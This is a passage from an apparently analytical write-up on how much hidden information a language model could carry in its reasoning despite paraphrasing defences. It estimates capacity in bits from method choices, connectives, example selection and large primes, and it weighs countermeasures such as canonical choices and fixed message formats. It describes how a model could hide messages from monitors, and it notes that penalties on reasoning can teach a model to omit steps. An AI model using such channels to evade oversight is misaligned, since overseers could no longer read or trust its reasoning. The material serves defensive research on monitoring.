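Suppose a page has 600 bits of entropy, and 20 of them come from the choice of what to say. Ideal paraphrasing lowers the limit on hidden information from 600 bits to 20, and paraphrasing the page again doesn't lower it further.

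Motwani and colleagues doubt that any sender reaches this upper bound on average. Reaching it would require the hidden message to determine every choice of meaning and the reader to recover each meaning without error. But sentences can be ambiguous. "She has wings", for example, might describe a bird or be a metaphor. Practical coding methods also fall somewhat short of the theoretical optimum. A model that hides its own intermediate results would lose more capacity because its tokens are sampled randomly.

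Real paraphrasers are not ideal, so signals in the wording can survive alongside those in the meaning. The total hidden information can then exceed the semantic entropy. This might have happened with the light paraphraser that Anwar and colleagues tested, which fully removed only one of six codes.

Signals hidden in a text's meaning are harder to remove than signals hidden in its wording, but they can carry less information. If Alice has four sentences to choose from, two for each of two meanings, her choice of sentence can carry two bits, while her choice of meaning can carry only one. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, Huo and Xiang (2026) prove a more general result for a sender whose text an attacker may alter. They show that hiding information in meanings never has a higher capacity than hiding it in individual symbols, unless the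 limit on changes to the text is looser for hiding in meanings.

### Four decisions with eight methods each

Suppose a model has to choose a method at four points in its reasoning, and each time it has eight equally acceptable methods that it uses equally often. There are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible combinations, so the semantic entropy is

4 × log₂ 8 = 12 bits.

Rewording cannot remove any of the bits carried by the choice of what to say. At the 3 bits per kilobyte that survived paraphrasing in Roger and Greenblatt's tests, carrying 12 bits would take four kilobytes of text.

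The figure falls quickly if one method is clearly best. A model that often chose a worse one would attract attention or get worse results. If it uses the best method with probability p and the other seven equally often, each decision has an entropy of

h(p) + (1 − p) × log₂ 7.

| How often the model uses the best method | Bits per decision | Bits for four decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (no method is better) | 3 | 12 |
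| 50% | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| 70% | 1.72 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 0.11 | 0.4 |

Assuming eight good methods is also generous, at least in mathematics. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected human solutions to 80 competition problems and found 217 distinct strategies, or about 2.7 per problem. When they asked four leading models to solve each problem in as many ways as possible, the models each found 110 to 184 valid strategies. Even if a model used all the human strategies equally often, its choice would carry at most about 1.4 bits per problem, or 5.8 bits for four problems.

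Models tend to use even fewer methods when they aren't asked for variety. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted the approaches in sets of 16 correct solutions to problems with at least three workable approaches. After reinforcement learning, the average fell from 2.30 to 1.79 for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and from 1.96 to 1.76 for a model with 7 billion. Training methods that reward varied solutions did not prevent the decline. With one such method, about 81% of the gain in textual variety came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach. Much of that variety is probably wording, which a paraphraser can remove.

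These counts leave out smaller choices that a paraphraser may also preserve. Yang and colleagues treat two solutions as the same strategy if they differ only in the order of the calculations, but a faithful paraphrase would usually keep that order. A solver who has to check three independent cases can take them in six orders, so the choice of order can carry up to 2.6 bits. In the packing task of Schulz and colleagues, the hidden values were in the particular selections the model tried, not in its overall method.

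On the other hand, a model can use only choices that still lead to an acceptable result. If it spreads its attempts evenly over eight methods and only two of them work, its choice has three bits of entropy, but a sender who needs the right answer can use only one. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, make a related point about training: high entropy may only mean that a model produces many different wrong answers. They propose a measure called effective entropy, which counts only correct outputs:

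H_eff = −Σ r(y) p(y) log p(y),

where r(y) is 1 if output y is correct and 0 if it is not. This still isn't semantic entropy, because it counts two wordings of the same correct solution as different outputs.

### Connectives and content

Researchers can calculate the entropy of tokens directly from a model's probabilities, so it would be convenient if those figures showed how much of the uncertainty concerns meaning. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, divide the entropy at each position into three parts. They drew up a list of 71 connectives, such as "wait" and "thus", together with formatting tokens. If s is the total probability of the tokens on the list, then

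H = h(s) + s × H(list) + (1 − s) × H(rest).

The term h(s) is the uncertainty about whether the next token will be on the list. H(list) is the uncertainty about which listed token it will be if it is on the list, and H(rest) is the uncertainty about which other token it will be if it is not. For example, suppose a model is equally likely to write a connective or a number. If it writes a connective, "so" and "thus" are equally likely, and if it writes a number, four numbers are equally likely. The entropy is

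1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 bits.

Papamichalis and Ruane call everything outside the list "content". The table shows their results for three 1.5-billion-parameter models that wrote their own reasoning. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 contains harder ones. R1-Distill was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's larger R1 model.

| Model and problems | Entropy per token | Connective or content | Which connective | Which content |
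|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 0.13 bits | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.38 bits | 20% | 12% | 69% |
| R1-Distill, GSM8K | 0.81 bits | 20% | 18% | 62% |
| R1-Distill, MATH-500 | 0.65 bits | 19% | 19% | 61% |

In the reasoning model, nearly 40% of the entropy therefore comes from the choice of whether to write a connective and which one. Wang and colleagues had found that the most uncertain tokens were often words such as "wait" and "however". By Papamichalis and Ruane's measure, connectives and formatting account for 35% to 39% of this model's most uncertain positions, so most of these positions are uncertain for other reasons.

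At 0.65 bits per token, a page of 750 tokens has about 490 bits of entropy, and about 300 of them are in the content. "Content" here means only that a token is not on the list, and Papamichalis and Ruane explicitly make no claim about its meaning, so the 300 bits are not a measure of what survives paraphrasing. For example, the choice between "big" and "large" counts as content, although a paraphraser can swap the words freely. Words counted as connectives can also carry meaning, since "wait" often introduces a second look at a step and "so" often introduces a conclusion.

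The two categories also carry overlapping information. In R1-Distill, the choice of connective gave 1.16 bits of information about the first content token after it, so a paraphraser that replaced every connective could still leave some of the same information in the words that follow. The exact shares depend on which words are on the list, and the study covers only mathematics and models with up to 3 billion parameters.

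To estimate semantic entropy itself, researchers would have to sample many pieces of reasoning about the same problem, group those with the same meaning and measure how evenly they fall into the groups. The grouping requires judgement. Lee and colleagues asked pairs of people whether two correct solutions used the same approach, and the two people agreed in 80% of cases. Finer groups would give a higher entropy, so researchers would have to report any estimate with their definition of "the same meaning".

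### Why a weaker paraphraser struggles

A paraphraser could try to replace the choices of what to say as well as the wording. But developers may have to use a weaker model that they can trust. According to Roger and Greenblatt, such a model may be unable to produce a good replacement, or may not understand the text well enough to know what it can safely change.

If a model explains an abstract idea using one of 16 suitable examples, its choice can carry four bits. Even if the paraphraser flags the example as a possible hidden signal, it may be unable to write an equally good explanation with a different one.

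Unusual numbers can carry far more. Some cryptographic programs need a large prime number, and a random 1,024-bit prime could hide over 1,000 bits of information, about as much as the total entropy of two pages of R1-Distill's reasoning. A weak model may recognize the risk but be unable to find another suitable prime. Ordinary software can generate one, but everything already calculated from the old prime would also have to change.

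With code, the main problem is that the monitor may be unable to tell whether the order of two commands matters, as in the earlier example. Motwani and colleagues point out that the same applies to an AI agent's actions. An agent may do one task before another because of an event the monitor did not observe, so the monitor cannot tell whether the order is a sensible response or a signal. If the monitor changes the order anyway, the agent's record of its actions may no longer match what happened, and its later steps can fail.

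### Standard formats and canonical choices

Developers can also leave the model fewer choices. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing text that is needlessly hard to paraphrase. This would encourage a model to use the standard example of an idea, such as the first one in the idea's Wikipedia article, and to take prime numbers from a common cryptographic library. Coding standards could limit the number of arbitrary choices in a program. By the table above, a model that made the standard choice 90% of the time could hide 0.75 bits per decision instead of 3. Applying the penalty to reasoning during training would be risky, however, because penalties on reasoning text can teach a model to leave steps out.

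Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, proposes a stricter approach for messages between AI agents. A program rejects any message that does not follow a fixed format, including the order of its fields, the names it may use and the precision of its numbers. Three fields can appear in six orders, so fixing the order removes up to 2.6 bits. It does nothing about the choice of plan, however. If the sender can choose freely among N acceptable plans and the receiver can tell them apart, the choice can still carry

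log₂ N bits,

or three bits for eight plans, however strict the format is.

Tailor proposes a fixed rule for choosing among acceptable plans, for example with public random numbers that the sender cannot influence. Applying such a rule to all four decisions in the earlier example would reduce the 12 bits to zero. But someone first has to identify all the acceptable plans, which may be as hard as the task itself. The rule also treats these plans as interchangeable, so it could discard one that the stronger model chose for good reason. In Tailor's experiments, leaks were harder to prevent in planning and tool use, where agents had more choices. The strictest version of the system took a median of 27.5 seconds per message.

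Experiments support the distinction between wording and meaning. Zhou and May found that signals in the meaning can survive ordinary paraphrasing, but that a defence aimed at them works much better. *Hand and Brain*, by Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, found the same. In one of its tests, such a defence cut the capacity from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision.
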